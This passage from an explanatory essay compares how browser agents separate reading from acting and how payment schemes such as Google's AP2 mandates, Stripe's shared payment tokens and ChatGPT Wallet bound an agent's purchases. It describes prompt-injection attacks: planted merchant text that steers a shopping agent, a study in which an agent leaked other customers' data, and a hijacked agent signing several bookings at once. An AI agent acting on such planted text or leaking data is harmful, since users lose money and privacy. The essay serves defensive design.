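Firefox separates reading from acting most firmly, but only because its agent never acts. Among the products that do act, Chrome comes closest to a read-only mode for particular sites, though a model decides which sites the agent may use. Claude for Chrome, Comet and a logged-in Atlas rely mostly on the model's judgment to separate reading from acting. SPIDES and Seip and colleagues' system enforce the separation within a page, but one needs labels that sites don't yet provide and the other prevents the agent from completing many tasks. Prismata interferes with fewer tasks, but a model chooses the permissions for every page.

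A designer can avoid part of the problem by giving the agent fewer tasks in the browser. The hotel agent could compare prices in a logged-out browser and use separate tools for the inbox and the calendar, where the harness can distinguish reading from writing. It would then need a logged-in page only for steps without such a tool, such as a hotel's own checkout or a consent screen, and the user should decide at those steps.

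## Payment as a separate mode

When an agent edits a calendar, the harness can check on its own whether the user allowed it. A payment also involves a seller, a bank and usually a card network. They can't look inside the harness, so they need proof of the agent's authority that they can check themselves. The harm from a payment is easier to limit than the harm from a leak, because the loss is a sum of money that the harness can cap in advance. A seller can also refund a card payment, or the user's bank can take the money back after a dispute (a chargeback). Instant bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments are usually much harder to recover.

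Agents already spend sums worth protecting. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, reports that purchases through Meta's Muse agent average over $200.

### Mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by agents. It relies on digital signatures, which the signer creates with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a document and whether it has changed since.

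AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and assembles the order. The merchant sells the product, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent. One company may fill several roles. No language model may run the trusted surface, and every check the protocol requires must run in ordinary code.

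AP2 uses signed authorisations called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. A closed mandate authorises one exact purchase, while an open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed Checkout | The merchant's signed order and a hash of it | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
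| Closed Payment | The payee, the exact amount, the payment method and the same hash | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Open Checkout | Acceptable merchants and items, and the agent's public key | The user, before leaving | The merchant |
| Open Payment | Limits on payees, amounts and dates, and the agent's public key | The user, before leaving | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

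A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a document. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed order. If a hotel raises its price from $380 to $395 after the user has approved the booking, the new order will have a different hash. The old mandates will no longer match it, so the purchase should fail.

AP2 accepts a signature from the user's own key, but it also allows the company that provides the agent to sign on the user's behalf after obtaining consent. When the company signs, merchants have to trust that it showed the user the right details.

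### Buying while the user is away

With the user present, the trusted surface shows the finished order and the user approves it. If the user plans to be away, they approve a set of limits instead, and the agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key. Let *c* be a closed mandate and *L₁* to *Lₙ* the limits in the matching open mandate. Once the signatures and hashes check out, the merchant or payment company accepts *c* only if

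*L₁*(*c*) ∧ … ∧ *Lₙ*(*c*).

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the payee, the payment method, the amount, the date, the number of payments and the total budget. The documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but its example gives 100.50, so a developer could easily set a limit that is wrong by a factor of 100.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on the order itself: a list of acceptable merchants and a list of acceptable items, which the merchant matches by identification number. Neither covers the quality of a hotel or the truth of its description. Developers may add their own limits if software can evaluate them. A limit on dates would catch a booking for 4 March instead of 3 April if the signed order included the dates.

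The shopping agent drafts the limits. For the hotel booking, it can't list any hotels until it has read the offers, and a dishonest hotel's offer may persuade the agent to list that hotel. IntentCap would accept a payee only from the user's own words, while AP2 accepts any payee on a list that the user has signed.

A merchant can also send the agent back for the user's approval. AP2's earlier specification, version 0.1, gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for up to $1,000. The merchant has three kinds of seats that qualify, and may either ask the user to choose or sell the cheapest. Asking the user helps prevent confusion, but a dishonest merchant has no reason to do it.

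### The hotel booking from request to charge

AP2's *Flow Examples* lists the steps of a purchase. With the user present, the $400 hotel booking would go roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong without breaking a mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The user asks for a room for at most $400 | The agent misreads the dates |
| 2 | The agent compares offers and picks a hotel | Planted text or a false description makes a worse room look best |
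| 3 | The hotel signs an order for $380 | The room doesn't match the hotel's description |
| 4 | The agent chooses a card and drafts both closed mandates | It chooses a card the user didn't want to use |
| 5 | The trusted surface shows the details, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check | The user approves out of habit |
| 6 | The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token | Nothing that changes the payee or the amount |
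| 7 | The hotel checks the order, and its payment processor checks the payment and charges $380 | Nothing that changes the order or the price |
| 8 | The hotel and the processor send signed receipts | The hotel later provides a worse room than it promised |

From step 6 onwards, the signatures give strong protection, but planted text has most of its effect in step 2. The hotel's signature in step 3 proves that the hotel made the offer, but it doesn't show that the offer is honest.

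If the user is away, they give approval before the agent has chosen a hotel. The agent could then book a poor room for $395 at any hotel on the list, and every check would pass. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and those in its examples last one hour. A short expiry gives an attacker less time, but an attack needs only one dishonest listing that the agent reads within that hour.

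### Payment tokens from Stripe and OpenAI

Stripe and OpenAI developed a different scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. An agent gives the seller a payment token that stands in for the user's card and works only within set limits. The limits in the protocol's *Delegate payment* include the merchant, checkout session, maximum amount, currency and expiry time.

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes the company's version, the shared payment token. For a $380 room, the agent would create a short-lived token that only this hotel can charge, for at most $380. The hotel never receives the card number. The agent can revoke the token at any time, and refunds work as they do for ordinary card payments. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, a token also stops working once the seller has charged the full amount.

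The main difference from AP2 is who sets the limits. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* shows a request that carries the secret key of the agent's operator and no signature from the user. The token protects the user against a seller who overcharges or a thief who steals it, but it doesn't restrain the agent, which could create a token for $3,800 as easily as one for $380. The operator's harness therefore has to enforce the user's $400 limit before creating the token. An open mandate in AP2 restrains the agent too, because companies outside the harness check the purchase against limits that the user approved.

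Card networks issue broader tokens. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes a Stripe manager on tokens from Mastercard and Visa that an agent can use with many sellers, as long as the purchases match what the customer intended. Such a token suits an agent that hasn't yet chosen a hotel, but the protection depends on how precisely somebody has recorded the customer's intent.

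Both schemes were still changing in late 2026. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in, where further work on AP2 will take place, according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases through agents, includes an extension for AP2 mandates. Stripe's tokens also work in UCP purchases, so a seller may not have to choose between the two schemes.

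OpenAI was the first to use the Agentic Commerce Protocol, for ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature. It launched the feature in autumn 2025 but soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). On 13 November 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, initially for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises that agents never get access to the card details and that every purchase requires a security check. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes this as a Face ID check. The wallet is closest to AP2's purchases with the user present, since the user has to authorise each purchase.

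### Whispers of Wealth

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether an attacker could mislead an agent that uses AP2. They built a shopping system based on AP2 version 0.1, with the user present during purchases. Its four agents handled shopping, the merchant's catalogue, payment processing and the user's credentials, and all ran on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. The task was always to buy basketball shoes for outdoor use, and each condition had ten trials.

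In one attack, a dishonest merchant planted text in a product description to promote its own shoes. The shopping agent ranked the shoes first in all ten trials, although in six trials they clearly didn't match something the user had asked for, such as a brand. Without planted text, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first.

In the other attack, a malicious user tried to get the system to reveal other customers' data. The system revealed the data in two of ten trials and made partial attempts to access it in three more.

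Neither attack forged or altered a signature, and the mandates remained valid. The faults lay in the model that chose the shoes and in the system that let a model decide whose customer data to retrieve. Version 0.2 requires the credential provider to check, in ordinary code, that an agent may use a payment credential. That should stop this kind of leak if developers apply the same rule to the rest of a customer's data.

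Ten trials with one older model are too few to estimate how often such attacks would work on current products. The study also measured which shoes the agent ranked first, not how many people would have approved them. Its main finding is still convincing because AP2 is designed to start checking a purchase only after the agent has chosen it.

Google doesn't appear to have replied to the study. AP2 version 0.2, whose examples date from April 2026, came after the study's first version in January and addresses the same kind of attack. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. It accepts that planted text may lead an agent to a bad product and relies on the signed limits to contain the damage. The page doesn't mention the study, so version 0.2 may be unconnected to it.

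### How firmly a limit bounds the loss

Suppose a hijacked agent holds an open mandate for one room at up to $400 and signs bookings with several hotels on the list at the same moment. Each booking is valid by itself. If the payment companies accept *n* of them, then

loss ≤ *n* × $400.

In AP2, *n* is meant to be 1. The agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. But the security page assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the model, which the same page treats as a potential attacker. This may be a drafting error. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A designer should therefore use a credential provider that rejects them, because the provider issues the payment tokens and can count them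 without relying on the agent.

### Disputes and refunds

The signed mandates and receipts also form a record for disputes. Version 0.1 of AP2 includes guidance on what this record would show if an agent bought blue shoes instead of red ones. If the user approved the order, their signature is on an order for blue shoes. If the agent bought them while the user was away, comparing the purchase with the signed limits should reveal the mistake. The guidance proposes that responsibility should usually fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, but it isn't binding because each payment network sets its own rules on who bears a loss.

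The record can therefore count against the user. Someone who signs for a poor room at $380 has given the hotel good evidence that they agreed to it, even if the agent recommended it because of planted text. The record doesn't include the pages the agent read, so if the hotel advertised a sea view only on its website, the signed order may not mention it. The harness could keep a copy of the page, or the agent could ask the hotel to put the promise in the order before the user signs.

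Card networks and banks don't yet routinely exchange information about what a user authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing a way to share this information. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the seller and its payment provider remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. These protections help most when a hotel charges the wrong amount or doesn't provide the room, and are less likely to help a user whose agent chose badly from honest offers.

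A signed limit records what the user authorised and, if somebody counts the payments, caps their loss, but it doesn't ensure that a $395 room is a good choice. An agent that buys while its user is away is therefore safest buying items the user has already picked or making bookings the user can cancel for free. AP2's two defined limits on orders don't cover cancellation terms, so a designer who wants the agent to book only refundable rooms has to add that limit and find hotels that will check it.
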